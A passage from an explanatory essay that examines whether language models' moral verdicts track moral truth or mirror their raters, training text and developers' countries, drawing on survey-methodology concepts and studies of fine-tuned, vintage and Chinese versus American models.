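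Wording and translation can't explain every difference. When Awad and colleagues reanalyzed the Moral Machine data using only people who looked at the pictures without opening the written descriptions, the same three clusters appeared. Those people could still have interpreted the pictures differently.

Finally, people use rating scales differently. Some populations may avoid the ends of a scale, or choose the middle when a question seems odd or impolite. The Yasawans gave almost the same mild rating to theft, poisoning, assault and a broken taboo, whether or not the act was deliberate. Sperber suggested that they might have thought pointing to the middle was the proper way to answer. That can't fully explain their ratings, because they rated hitting someone less harshly when it was in self-defense. But a habit of this kind could account for part of the variance between societies in the overall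 harshness of their ratings, which was 1.05. The variance between societies in the effect of intent, which a habit of giving harsh or mild ratings would distort less, was only 0.26.

### Checking whether a questionnaire measures the same thing

Psychologists use tests of measurement invariance to find out whether a questionnaire works in the same way in different populations. The tests assume that several items reflect one underlying attitude, so that a person's answer to any one of them is

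answer = τ + λ × attitude + noise.

The loading λ is how much the expected answer rises when the attitude increases by one unit. The intercept τ is the expected answer from someone whose attitude is zero. Each item has its own τ and λ.

A questionnaire has configural invariance if the same items belong together in every population. It has metric invariance if each item's loading is also the same everywhere, and scalar invariance if the intercepts are the same too. Researchers need metric invariance to compare differences within one population with differences within another, and scalar invariance to compare the populations' averages.

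Suppose answers about divorce, abortion and euthanasia all reflect a general permissiveness. In country A, the euthanasia item has an intercept of 2 and a loading of 1, so a person whose permissiveness is 4 answers 2 + 4 = 6. In country B, the local word for euthanasia also suggests murder, which lowers the intercept to 0, so an equally permissive person answers 4. On a scale from 1 to 10, these answers fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. This is a failure of scalar invariance, which produces a false disagreement. If the loading in country B were 0.5 instead of 1, metric invariance would fail as well. Two people whose permissiveness differed by four units would then give answers four points apart in country A but only two points apart in country B.

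Real questionnaires often fail tests of measurement invariance. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* examines five items about whether good and evil are real forces in the world. The items failed the strict tests of metric and scalar invariance. The researchers could compare the groups' averages only after the items passed a more lenient test, which required letting one item's intercept vary between groups.

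Results for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the forerunner of the MFQ-2, are mixed. *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable* found the same five moral concerns in 30 societies, but the items' loadings differed between WEIRD and other cultures. *A quantitative survey measure of moral evaluations of patient substance misuse* cites an earlier study in which the questionnaire fitted poorly across 27 countries. Its own survey of health workers in California, urban France and urban China reached only configural invariance. It lists possible reasons, including culturally specific readings of the wording, a mix of online and paper forms, and different pressures to give a respectable answer.

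These checks need several items that reflect the same attitude, so they can't validate a single verdict on divorce. They can also miss a habit that affects every item equally. If everyone in country B takes one point off every answer and the items have equal loadings, the statistics will show perfect scalar invariance, and the habit will look like a less permissive attitude.

Comparing the order of cases within each country avoids this problem, because subtracting a point from every rating leaves the order unchanged. Asking people to choose between two actions, as the trolley study did, avoids rating scales. What people are willing to admit can still affect their choices. Awad and colleagues found that people more often accepted pushing the man in countries where it is easy to form new relationships, with a correlation of 0.64. They suggest that where relationships are harder to replace,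 people may hide an opinion that makes them look untrustworthy, or stop holding it.

### The circumstances of the act and the culture of the raters

A model that tracks moral truth can judge crossing on red acceptable in a city where the lights are broken and wrong in a city where they work. But it shouldn't give different verdicts on the same crossing in the same city because Norwegians rated one copy of the case and Nigerians rated the other.

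Two copies could give opposite answers to a vague question without disagreeing morally. If a researcher asks only whether crossing on red is wrong, each copy has to imagine a street, and it may imagine the kind its raters know. The difference should disappear once the question describes the street. Copies may also differ in their factual beliefs, so two that disagree about unknowing incest might agree if the question stated that no catastrophe would follow. If they still disagree once the question settles the facts and circumstances, the raters' moral views are a much more likely cause.

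Whether an act is wrong can depend on local customs. Showing someone the sole of a shoe is an insult in some countries and means nothing in others, so the same gesture can be wrong in one place and innocent elsewhere, even if insulting people is wrong everywhere. A Swede and a Jordanian who both know the custom where the gesture is made can give the same verdict on it.

### If moral truth varies by culture

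Relativists go further and hold that basic moral standards themselves vary. On this view, an act is right or wrong only according to some culture's moral code, much as an act is legal or illegal only under some country's law. Relativists can disagree about whose code counts, and the test would have to change depending on the answer.

If the relevant moral code is that of the people who act, divorce might be permissible for an Australian couple and wrong for a Pakistani couple. A copy trained on Australians and a copy trained on Pakistanis should both give those two verdicts, as long as the researcher states in each question where the couple lives. We should still expect verdicts to be invariant across rater pools, because the raters' culture doesn't affect which code applies to the couple.

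If the relevant code is that of the people who judge, the Australian copy could correctly approve of both divorces while the Pakistani copy correctly condemned both. Agreement between the copies would then be evidence against tracking, because at least one of them would have departed from its own culture's code. And if the code is simply what most people in the culture think, a copy that mirrors their opinions also tracks moral truth, so the test can't distinguish the two. A relativist can avoid this by saying that a code includes commitments whose consequences most people haven't worked out. The researcher would then have to compare each copy's verdicts with what its own raters conclude after learning the facts and hearing objections.

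The usual argument for relativism starts from moral diversity. In 1947 the Executive Board of the American Anthropological Association argued that one society may regard as antisocial what another considers a human right. Opponents reply that disagreement alone proves little, since people have also disagreed about the age of the planet, which has a correct answer. Relativists can respond that evidence eventually settled the planet's age, while nothing comparable has settled the morality of divorce. Jackson and Medvedev's results give this response some support, because values diverged over four decades of increasing contact between countries. But countries can have more contact without arguing carefully about values, and Jackson and Medvedev mention that non-Western countries may have reaffirmed traditional values as their power and resources grew.

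Relativists have more trouble with disagreement inside countries. If 38 percent of Americans call divorce justifiable, it isn't clear whether the American moral code permits it. A relativist could assign codes to smaller groups, such as religious communities, but those have dissenters too. If relativists keep dividing groups to avoid dissent, each person ends up with a separate code, and nobody can be morally mistaken except by their own standards.

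Another reply is that ordinary people don't treat morality as relative. In one of Barrett and colleagues' stories, a man hit a weak person because he believed that toughening the person up was praiseworthy. No society treated his belief as an excuse, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that some form of belief in objective morality might be nearly universal. But in the story, the man's own community disagreed with him, so a cultural relativist would also condemn him for breaking its code.

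By contrast, *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that people tended to condemn an act less severely if it happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities approved of it. This looks like relativism about other people's customs, but people may instead care less about distant wrongs, or trust the authorities to know something they don't. Either way, what people believe about the nature of morality doesn't establish whether they are right.

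If a more moderate relativism is true, the test could still find some moral truths that hold across populations. The philosopher David Wong holds that there is more than one true morality, but that each must make cooperation possible. This fits Curry and colleagues' findings fairly well, because all 60 societies could value both family and group while ranking them differently. If Wong is right, models trained on different populations should all give the verdict that betraying a brother for no reason is wrong. Their verdicts might differ on whether to report him to the police for theft, and the differing verdicts could both be right.

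## Do models trained on different people's judgments or texts reach different verdicts?

Researchers have tried parts of the imagined comparison on real models. Some trained copies of the same model on ratings from different people, and the copies ended up a few percentage points apart. Others changed the pretraining text. A model trained only on English text published before 1930 contradicted a modern one on ten of twelve moral questions.

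### One model, different raters

Ali and colleagues varied almost nothing but the raters. Their American and German participants gave 27,375 ratings of answers drawn from a single set of 1,761, so differences between groups should reflect the raters and not the topics. An open model without safety filtering wrote the answers, and it was sometimes instructed to reply as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person. One prompt was a question about why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid, and the model's answer accepted the premise.

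Two of the five qualities matter here, toxicity and emotional awareness. Toxicity meant rudeness, disrespect, threats or attacks on cultural, racial or gender groups. Emotional awareness meant correctly identifying the user's emotions and taking them into account. Groups of raters differed on both. Each group's copy of a model learned from the same number of ratings as the copy it was compared with. The seven base models had between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. GPT-4o mini then scored the copies' answers.

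| Groups compared | How their ratings differed | How the copies differed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Men rated answers 18% less toxic | The women's copy was less toxic by 0.035 |
| Liberals and conservatives | Conservatives rated answers 27% more emotionally aware | The liberals' copy was more emotionally aware by 0.049 |
| White and Black raters | Black raters rated answers 44% more emotionally aware | The White raters' copy was more emotionally aware by 0.046 |

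The gaps between copies were 3 to 5 percentage points and were consistent across the seven models. Chance alone would rarely produce any of them.

The copies also seem to have differed only on the quality their raters had judged, while sharing a general improvement from training. Copies trained on women's toxicity ratings and copies trained on men's showed no detectable difference in emotional awareness, and copies trained on different groups' ratings of emotional awareness showed none in toxicity. But fine-tuning on everyone's toxicity ratings raised emotional awareness by 0.068, almost as much as the 0.083 from fine-tuning on ratings of emotional awareness.

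The choice of test questions affects what agreement between models shows. If Swedes and Americans rate answers about divorce, the copies of a model trained on each group's ratings may still agree about euthanasia simply because nobody rated any answers about it. That agreement shouldn't count as invariance, because the raters never had a chance to change it.

Fine-tuning on everyone's ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the women's and men's copies. Both groups evidently preferred less toxic answers, and most of what the copies learned was the same. For emotional awareness, the gap between the liberals' and conservatives' copies was more than half of the total improvement of 0.083, so who did the rating mattered much more than it did for toxicity.

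### What lenient raters teach a model

In all three comparisons, the copy trained by the group that rated the original answers more leniently improved less. The most likely reason is that lenient ratings leave less for training to correct. If women rate an insult as toxic and men don't, training moves the women's copy away from similar insults and changes the men's copy less. Similarly, if a rater scores a cold reply as emotionally aware, training on that score doesn't push the model toward a warmer one.

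But leniency doesn't always have this effect. Preference fine-tuning depends on the difference between two answers' scores, r(A) − r(B). If men subtracted one point from every toxicity rating, the difference between an insult and a polite reply would stay the same, and so would the training signal. The copies will differ if men are lenient about insults in particular. They can also differ because ratings can't go below 1. Suppose women give the insult a 5 and the polite reply a 1. A man who subtracts a point wherever he can gives them a 4 and a 1, so the difference shrinks from four points to three. A fixed cutoff for what counts as toxic would have a similar effect, since a small shift can move an answer across it.

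So a model that copies a rater can inherit the rater's habits in using the rating scale as well as their moral opinions. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, developed a way to separate how severe a rater thinks an answer is from the number the rater gives it. They check whether a rater's higher scores go with a higher chance that an answer is harmful, and whether the rater separates harmful answers from harmless ones. To decide which answers are harmful, they use the ratings of either trained raters who follow written guidelines or the rest of the crowd.

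A group that gives low ratings but ranks the answers in the right order can do well on both checks, while a group that really disagrees about harm, seeing none in what others call harmful, will do badly. Ali and colleagues' three gaps could come from either kind of leniency, so they don't establish the real disagreement among raters that the invariance test needs.

GPT-4o mini scored every copy, and those scores determined which copies counted as improved. The scores agreed with those of human experts 85 percent of the time, but the experts had their own standard too. The result may partly mean that White and liberal raters' ideas of emotional awareness are closer to the standard behind GPT-4o mini's scores. If Black or conservative participants had scored the final answers, they might have preferred the copies trained on their own ratings.

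The ratings were also not moral verdicts, and the raters came from two WEIRD countries. Members of the same group often disagreed. Their agreement on toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement makes it harder for a copy to learn anything distinctive about its group.

The copies also had a large shared source in their pretraining. Ali and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a model's existing parameters unchanged and trains a small number of additional ones. Whatever the seven base models had learned about men and women from their training text therefore remained in their copies.

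### Training on whole countries

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes reward models fine-tuned separately on the choices of people from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The researchers left out Americans and Britons because they represented the majority opinion in the data. Before any country-specific training, a general reward model scored 58.6 on average, ranging from 51.6 for Mexico to 64.1 for South Africa. If these scores are percentages of choices predicted correctly, as is usual for reward models, guessing would score 50, and the general model did barely better than that on Mexicans' choices.

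Country-specific reward models could therefore differ a lot. But a reward model only scores answers, so completing the comparison would require training one language model against the Mexican reward model and another against the Canadian one, then asking both the same moral questions.

The study's filtering method would also be risky here, because two copies trained with it could differ by more than the two publics do. It fine-tunes only on choices that seem specific to a country. This makes sense for a developer who wants to serve Chileans better, but it discards the choices that Chileans share with everyone else.

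Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained models on World Values Survey answers rather than ratings. They defined 63 profiles by country, sex, age and education, asked models to answer as each kind of person, and compared the results with real people's answers. Their measure, the normalized Wasserstein distance, is the average distance answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other, divided by the largest distance possible. Suppose half of a group answers 1 on a ten-point scale and half answers 10, while the model always answers 1. Half of the model's answers would have to move nine steps, so the average move is 4.5 steps. Dividing that by the largest possible move, 9, gives a distance of 0.5.

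The researchers fine-tuned Bielik, a Polish model, on the five profiles it had matched worst, using fewer than 1,200 training examples and less than 15 minutes on one processor. The mismatch fell by 16.8 percent, and the match improved for all five profiles. In the weighted-average model of training, the pass-through equals the fraction by which the distance between a copy and the people it learns from shrinks, so it would be about 0.17 here. Longer training might well raise it.

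The improvement also made Bielik match some people less well. Before the fine-tuning, it matched older Americans worst. Afterward, it matched older Chinese people worst, and the two lists of worst-matched people did not overlap. If two populations disagree, moving a model toward one can easily move it away from the other.

However, Bielik was answering in character. The experiment shows that a little survey data can improve an imitation of older Americans, but it doesn't show whether that data changes the verdict Bielik gives when the prompt doesn't mention a particular person.

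### A model that stops in 1930

Changing the pretraining text is a much bigger intervention. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents the best-known vintage language model, talkie. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

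Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, compared talkie's moral verdicts with those of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They were preparing for another study, on whether talking to talkie would make people less inclined to think that morals have declined since the 1920s, and needed moral questions both models could answer. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, which the models had to complete with a judgment and a reason. For example, a 1936 question about whether married women should earn money became a sentence about a married woman taking a paid job when her husband can support the household.

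The twelve subjects were married women's paid work, contraception, the death penalty, physical punishment of children, euthanasia, abortion, interracial marriage, premarital sex, same-sex relations, women in high political office, police permits for buying guns, and employing an openly homosexual teacher. The models gave opposite verdicts on ten. Talkie's verdict was "justifiable" for both the death penalty for murder and hitting a child who misbehaves.

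The two models agreed on two of the twelve questions, or 17 percent, very close to the 18 percent expected if each mirrors its training data but errs one time in ten. If the twelve questions were independent disagreement cases, the result would favor mirroring over tracking by nearly 200,000 to 1. But they are far from independent, since half of them concern sex, marriage or reproduction. It is also unclear whether all twelve are disagreement cases, because no surveys recorded public opinion on these subjects in the 1920s.

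#### How the questions got there

The selection favored subjects on which people disagree or have changed their minds. Yakura and colleagues began with about 420 question wordings from repeated surveys and from Gallup polls first run between 1935 and 1969. They added 44 from the General Social Survey, an American survey with relevant questions going back to 1972, choosing the question in each subject area on which opinion had changed most. Then they removed questions about facts, predictions or the respondent's own behavior, and any that a reader in 1930 wouldn't have understood. That left 41, of which they used twelve.

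Contested questions are the right ones for an invariance test. But the ten-out-of-twelve result isn't an estimate of how often old and modern text lead to opposite verdicts in general, and Yakura and colleagues warn against treating the twelve questions as a neutral sample of moral topics. A list that included betraying a friend or robbing a widow would presumably have produced far more agreement.

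The verdicts are less firm than a score of ten out of twelve suggests. Yakura and colleagues sampled each model 25 times per question, plus once with randomness turned off, and gave priority to the side it took most often. Answers on euthanasia and hitting children fell on both sides. GPT-5.5 took no position in 94 of its first 300 answers, so the researchers restricted it to two choices. Some of the contradictions may therefore depend on a modern verdict that the model would not otherwise have given.

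#### Whose opinions does talkie repeat?

If talkie mirrors the views of people of its time, its verdicts should match theirs. Yakura and colleagues compared its verdicts on the eight questions taken from Gallup with the oldest poll results for each, and talkie matched the majority view on five. Random guessing would match at least five 36 percent of the time. Leaving out abortion, because the old poll covered specific cases and the new sentence didn't, gives five matches out of seven, and random guessing would do at least that well 23 percent of the time.

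So the polls provide little evidence that talkie repeats majority opinion. They don't rule it out either, since the earliest came several years after talkie's training text ends and some came decades later. Talkie may also be repeating the views of a narrower group, the people whose writing was published and preserved, who may have disagreed with most people around them.

People who chatted with talkie also noticed that its answers would support equality in general and then contradict that principle when judging a particular group. Both the principle and the conflicting judgment were presumably common in the old texts, and talkie reproduced both without resolving the conflict. This matters if moral truth is what people would endorse on reflection, because a model that tracked what the writers would have endorsed on reflection would not have reproduced both.

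Some of the ten contradictions may not be moral disagreements. The sentences give no time or place for the act, and abortion was far more dangerous for women in the 1920s than it is now. Talkie's one-word judgment of interracial marriage was "unsuccessful", and the reason it gave was that racial differences were hostile to harmony. That is partly a prediction, and it may sometimes have come true where the law and the neighbors were hostile to such couples. The same prediction is compatible with the verdict that the marriage was right and the neighbors were wrong.

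#### The missing control

GPT-5.5 and talkie differ in much more than the date of their training text. They also differ in design, ability and style, and GPT-5.5 was later trained on how to answer people, while the version of talkie that supplied the verdicts had no instruction tuning. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by David Rozado in which most conversational models leaned left on political tests, while the versions without such training were comparatively neutral. However, a model that answers political questions more or less at random would also score near the middle. Some of the difference between their verdicts may therefore come from OpenAI's fine-tuning rather than the text.

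Yakura and colleagues acknowledge that no available model differs from talkie only in its cutoff date. For future work, they recommend a closer match than GPT-5.5, a model that talkie's makers also released, with the same architecture and training budget but trained on modern web text. Asking it the same twelve questions would remove the differences in size and most of the differences in training method.

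Even a comparison with this twin would not isolate the effect of the text's date. The web contains forum arguments, product reviews and advice from people who would never have published anything in 1920. Talkie's text also contains errors made by scanning software. If the twins contradicted each other, that could reflect a change since 1930 in moral opinion or in whose opinions get written down.

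### Starting from scratch or retraining a modern model

A vintage model may also contain information from after its period. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that talkie could name the American president of 1936. Their own model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on English text written between 1700 and 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. Developers usually have a modern model write sample answers for the later training that teaches a model to answer questions. To try to keep modern opinion out, Luo and colleagues instead took their answers from the old documents and rejected any answer that used a word missing from its source passage, apart from common function words.

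Later material got in anyway. Some of TypewriterLM's answers contained information about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to series that began before 1913 and continued for decades. The library catalog dated every volume by the year its series began, so later volumes were mistaken for earlier ones. Such leaks were rare. Even by a lenient standard, TypewriterLM's answers reflected at most 0.6 percent of later events. But researchers usually can't date an attitude the way they can date an event, and Luo and colleagues warn that later social values could have leaked in without their tests detecting them.

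A leak should make an old model's verdicts more like a modern model's, so leaks are unlikely to explain talkie's ten contradictions with GPT-5.5, but they could explain an agreement. If a vintage model approved of racial equality, a researcher would have to rule out that it had read about the Civil Rights Act.

Chinese text is even harder to date. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Chinese books written before 1840. Liu's first attempt dated each book by the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines. This assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty because of his surname. Liu then gave the resulting model a list of emperors' reign names ending with the one in use in 1840, and the model added the next one, which began in 1851.

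Liu re-dated the collection and trained a new model with 983 million parameters on 12,262 books. An audit still found prefaces from the 1840s, notes by a 1924 editor and at least four books that probably date from after 1840, and none of Liu's tests on the model itself would have revealed them. In one of Liu's smaller models, adding later court records and books equal to only 2.7 percent of the training text removed about half of the extra difficulty the model had in predicting accounts of events after 1840. This result concerns historical knowledge, and nobody knows whether late text affects a model's moral attitudes as easily.

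Neither Luo and colleagues nor Liu tested moral verdicts. Comparing their models' verdicts would be useful, because English writers before 1913 and Chinese writers before 1840 had far fewer sources in common than the writers behind any two modern chatbots. If both models condemned the same act, shared text would be a less convincing explanation. But Lüshi-1840 is probably too weak to use yet. It has not been trained to answer questions, and it scored 34.1 percent on a multiple-choice test of classical Chinese where guessing would score 25 percent. The test was in modern Chinese, which disadvantaged the model, but at this level its verdicts could easily differ from TypewriterLM's by chance. Its training text also leans heavily toward official histories, commentaries on the classics, and Buddhist and Daoist scriptures, so it would represent the views of officials and monks better than those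 of farmers.

In an older project, *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided the shortage of old text by starting with a modern model. They continued pretraining two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st, producing 18 models. They then taught the models to follow instructions with examples chosen to convey no moral preferences, and assembled 5,104 questions to measure values along 19 dimensions. These models can converse about the 13th century far more easily than a model trained only on text from that century.

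But the models were all trained on the modern web first, so Llama 3 already contained a great deal of 21st-century moral opinion before its training on medieval text. The extra training may have hidden this opinion without removing it. Liu cites an argument by Ted Underwood and colleagues that neither prompting nor fine-tuning removes anachronism from a modern model. If the 13th-century and 21st-century versions of Llama agreed that slavery is wrong, the obvious explanation would be that both had learned it from the web. Disagreement would be more informative, because the effect of the old text would have had to outweigh that of the modern text.

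Qiu and colleagues also had a different aim, which was for AI systems to learn how human morality progresses. Two of their three benchmarks reward closeness to the values of later centuries, which assumes that later values are better. A researcher testing whether models track moral truth can use their models but would need a different way to score them.

### How much of the difference gets through?

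The few available figures suggest that differences between raters carry over to models trained on their feedback. The gaps between Ali and colleagues' copies were small, but so were the gaps between their raters. If the 18 percent difference between men and women is a difference in odds, as is usual for the kind of statistical model they used, then when 50 percent of women call an answer toxic, about 45 percent of men do. The raters would differ by 5 points and the copies by 3.5, a ratio of 0.7.

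This is only a rough guide, not a true pass-through, because the two gaps measure different things. The people rated answers that another model had written, while GPT-4o mini rated the copies' own answers. Still, it shows why a small gap between copies is weak evidence of invariance. The 0.17 from Bielik is closer to a true pass-through, but it comes from role-play after a few minutes of training. Neither figure is much help in predicting what would happen if thousands of Swedes and Americans rated answers about divorce.

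Talkie and GPT-5.5 mostly reach opposite verdicts, so the difference between them looks large. To calculate a pass-through, we would also need to know how much the writers of their pretraining texts disagreed, and we don't have that figure. If the writers were only moderately divided, the models may even have exaggerated the difference.

Text may matter more than feedback, but we can't tell from these experiments because they differ in how much they changed. Ali and colleagues trained copies of a model on small batches of ratings, and the copies shared all their pretraining, which limited how far apart they could move. Yakura and colleagues compared two models with different text, developers and later training, any of which could have pushed them apart. No one has yet trained a vintage model and its modern twin on the same ratings, or two copies of a vintage model on opposing ratings.

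The contradictions between talkie and GPT-5.5 count against the idea that any model trained on enough human writing will give the same moral answers. They don't show that both models fail to track moral truth. GPT-5.5 is more capable and was trained on about another century of argument, so it might have correctly answered most of the questions that talkie got wrong. But people who talked to GPT-5.5 described its judgments as familiar and broadly in line with their own values, and they would have found the same if it was just reflecting those values back to them.

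## Do models built in different countries give the same moral answers?

The chatbots that most people use come from companies in the United States and China, and researchers have often compared their moral answers. These comparisons are less controlled than fine-tuning copies of one model. Chinese and American models give similar answers to most of the moral questions that researchers have tried, and the clearest exceptions are political questions. If each company's model mirrored the public of its own country, the models should disagree wherever the two publics do.

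### Twenty models and two publics

The early evidence came almost entirely from American models. In 2023, Mohammad Atari and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models answered the World Values Survey more like people in countries culturally close to the United States than people elsewhere. Tao and colleagues found that OpenAI's models expressed values similar to those of the English-speaking and Protestant European countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. Neither study could show whether these values came from American developers or from something that developers everywhere share.

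Haslett and colleagues could examine this because Chinese companies had by then released strong models. They tested ten Chinese models, including DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and Kimi K2, and ten American ones, including Claude Opus 4, GPT-4.1 and Llama 4. Each model answered the MFQ-2 and the 19 WVS items on justifiable acts 20 times under each set of instructions. The researchers averaged each model's answers and compared the WVS averages with the answers of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents.

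They first rescaled every person's and every model's ratings to average zero. Then they calculated the cosine similarity between each person and each model:

similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²),

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the person's and the model's rescaled ratings of item i. The similarity is 1 if the two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

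Rescaling removes the effect of a habit of giving high or low ratings, but it also removes real differences in permissiveness. A model that rates divorce 9, euthanasia 7 and suicide 5 has a similarity of 1 with a person who rates them 6, 4 and 2, even though their ratings of euthanasia fall on opposite sides of the midpoint. So a model can be very similar to Americans by this measure and still give a different verdict from most of them on a particular act.

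All the models answered more like Americans than like Chinese respondents, and where a model was built made little difference. On the WVS, a model's similarity to American respondents was on average 0.30 higher than its similarity to Chinese respondents. This gap was about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones. On the MFQ-2, the gap was about 0.18, and the model's origin made no detectable difference.

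Those gaps were measured between Chinese respondents and models already answering in Chinese. A second analysis also varied the nationality in the prompt. Matching the language to the respondent raised similarity on the WVS by 0.042, and matching the nationality raised it by 0.038, so both effects were real but small. Telling a model that it was Chinese raised similarity slightly more for the American models than for the Chinese ones.

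The main WVS comparison covers only seven American and eight Chinese models because five others, including GPT-4o and the Chinese model ERNIE 4.5, refused to answer some items, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 attempts. The average Chinese MFQ-2 answers also leaned slightly toward individual Americans. Haslett and colleagues checked whether this could explain their result and found that all 20 models leaned toward Americans much more strongly than the Chinese average did.

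They also removed items one at a time to see which were responsible for the gap. On the MFQ-2, the care statements accounted for about a third of it. Americans and the models rated these statements highest, while Chinese participants gave them only average ratings. On the WVS, the largest contributions came from homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming government benefits illegally. Chinese respondents found homosexuality and casual sex less justifiable than Americans did, and corporal punishment and illegal benefit claims more justifiable. The Chinese models, on average, rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than the American models did, the opposite of the difference between Chinese and American respondents.

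These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that each model reflects the moral views of people in the country where it was built, but all of the models might still reflect the views of Americans.

### More liberal than the average American

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) found that better models matched Americans' moral judgments less closely, though they should match more closely if models were mirroring Americans in general. Kirgis asked 21 models from six companies to rate how wrong people's behavior was in 116 short scenes, such as an employee joking with competitors about how badly his company had done. Kirgis then compared the ratings with those of a nationally representative American sample. The models mostly judged cruelty and unfairness more harshly than Americans did, and disloyalty, disobedience and impurity more leniently.

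On this test, the larger and more capable models at almost every company were further from the American average. Models from Meta, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek were closer to it than recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *The Convergent Ethics of AI?* (2025) reports that six leading models all put care and fairness above authority, loyalty and sanctity.

Models can also agree with one another while differing from the people they are compared with. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) compares the verdicts of 13 models with human verdicts on a set of English stories and a set of Chinese stories. Twelve of the models were more lenient than people on the English stories, and all 13 were on the Chinese ones. The human verdicts came from particular groups rather than representative samples, but a model that copied either group should have been harsher than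 that group about as often as it was more lenient.

India is a similar case. Agarwal and Sitaram (2025), in *Fluent but Foreign*, tested six models built for Indian users and six global ones against national surveys of Indian opinion. The Indian models matched Indian values no better than the global models did, and an American respondent matched them better than any of the Indian models. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) covers 20 countries and finds that every model matched the United States best, by a wide margin. This is compatible with Kirgis's results, because a model can match the United States better than it matches other countries without matching it very closely.

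A model could be more liberal than the average American because it reflects the views of a narrower group, such as people who write a lot online or the staff who set a company's rules. It could also have reasoned its way to a view that most Americans don't hold.

### How closely do the models agree?

So far the comparisons have been between models and people. Other studies compare models with each other or measure how widely their answers vary.

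*Cross-Cultural Value Alignment Frameworks for Responsible AI Governance* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese and Western models, drawing much of its evidence on dilemmas from a 2024 study by Jiaqing Yuan and colleagues. In that study, models had to choose between two good things. Overall, they chose truth over loyalty in 93 percent of cases, long-term over short-term interests in 84 percent, and the community over the individual in 72 percent. Chinese and Western models had much the same preferences. The preference for the community is some evidence against the idea that the models have simply absorbed American individualism. However, those models are now old, and in a separate series of dilemmas that grew steadily worse, models differed more over authority as the series went on.

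The models' answers also vary less than people's preferences do. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) recruited 15,000 people from nationally representative panels in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India for *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. Each person saw 20 everyday chatbot requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose among four replies to each. For most requests, one reply reflected traditional or survival values, one reflected secular or self-expression values, and one was balanced. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge which values the models' replies reflected.

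People's scores in every country spread across the whole range. The models' English replies fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expression corner, where only 41 percent of people's scores fell. Part of this contrast is an artifact, because each person's score is based on only a few choices and so scatters more than a model's, which is based on all the relevant requests. But chance wouldn't put 21 models in the same corner. Their replies in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way, though less strongly, and some models shifted toward traditional and survival values in Hindi.

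These were choices between styles of advice, not moral verdicts, but they reveal a problem for the invariance test. In 60 to 80 percent of cases, a set of four replies from one model contained no traditional reply, or no survival-oriented one. Raters can't express a preference for a reply they aren't shown. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues trained models on such data using four standard methods, none of the methods taught the models the missing values. Two copies of a model, one trained on Swedish ratings and the other on Jordanian ratings, could therefore stay alike because both groups chose among nearly identical answers.

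The models could write the missing replies. When the researchers asked one model for four replies that represented diverse values, the share of sets containing a traditional reply rose from 15 to 60 percent. So the models share a default that doesn't reflect the limits of what they know.

#### Agreement rises with capability

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property. From each model's choices, they calculated a score for each outcome, called its utility, so that the model would usually prefer the outcome with the higher utility. The better two models did on a general knowledge test, the more similar their utilities were, and this held across different families of models.

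Weaker models also choose less consistently, and inconsistency alone makes two models' utility scores less similar. If two models had identical preferences but one often answered at random, their scores would still differ. Some of the convergence may therefore come from less noise rather than a change in what the models prefer.

Chinese and American models agreed very closely in the most recent comparison. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six Chinese and four American models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model repeatedly chose the morally better of two imaginary people, each described by two acts, and these choices produced a ranking of 160 people. The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.939 and never fell below 0.904. An older, much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, had a correlation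 of only 0.772 with the others.

Easy comparisons probably account for much of that figure, because the 160 people ranged from heroes to serious criminals. The researchers also picked five harder comparisons, in which one person had an extreme virtue and a minor wrong, and the other had two minor virtues. On their scale, running into a burning building to save a stranger is an extreme virtue, punching a friend in an argument is a minor wrong, and returning a lost wallet is a minor virtue. Twenty-five people split on these comparisons, with majorities of 56 to 72 percent, but all ten models favored the person with the extreme virtue every time.

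People disagreed on these questions, but the majority sided with the models in all five comparisons. If the same majority exists in both countries, a Chinese model and an American model that each mirrored its own public would also have agreed. The models' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement on questions where the two publics have opposite majorities. No study of current models from both countries seems to have selected such questions.

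### Where the developer's country matters

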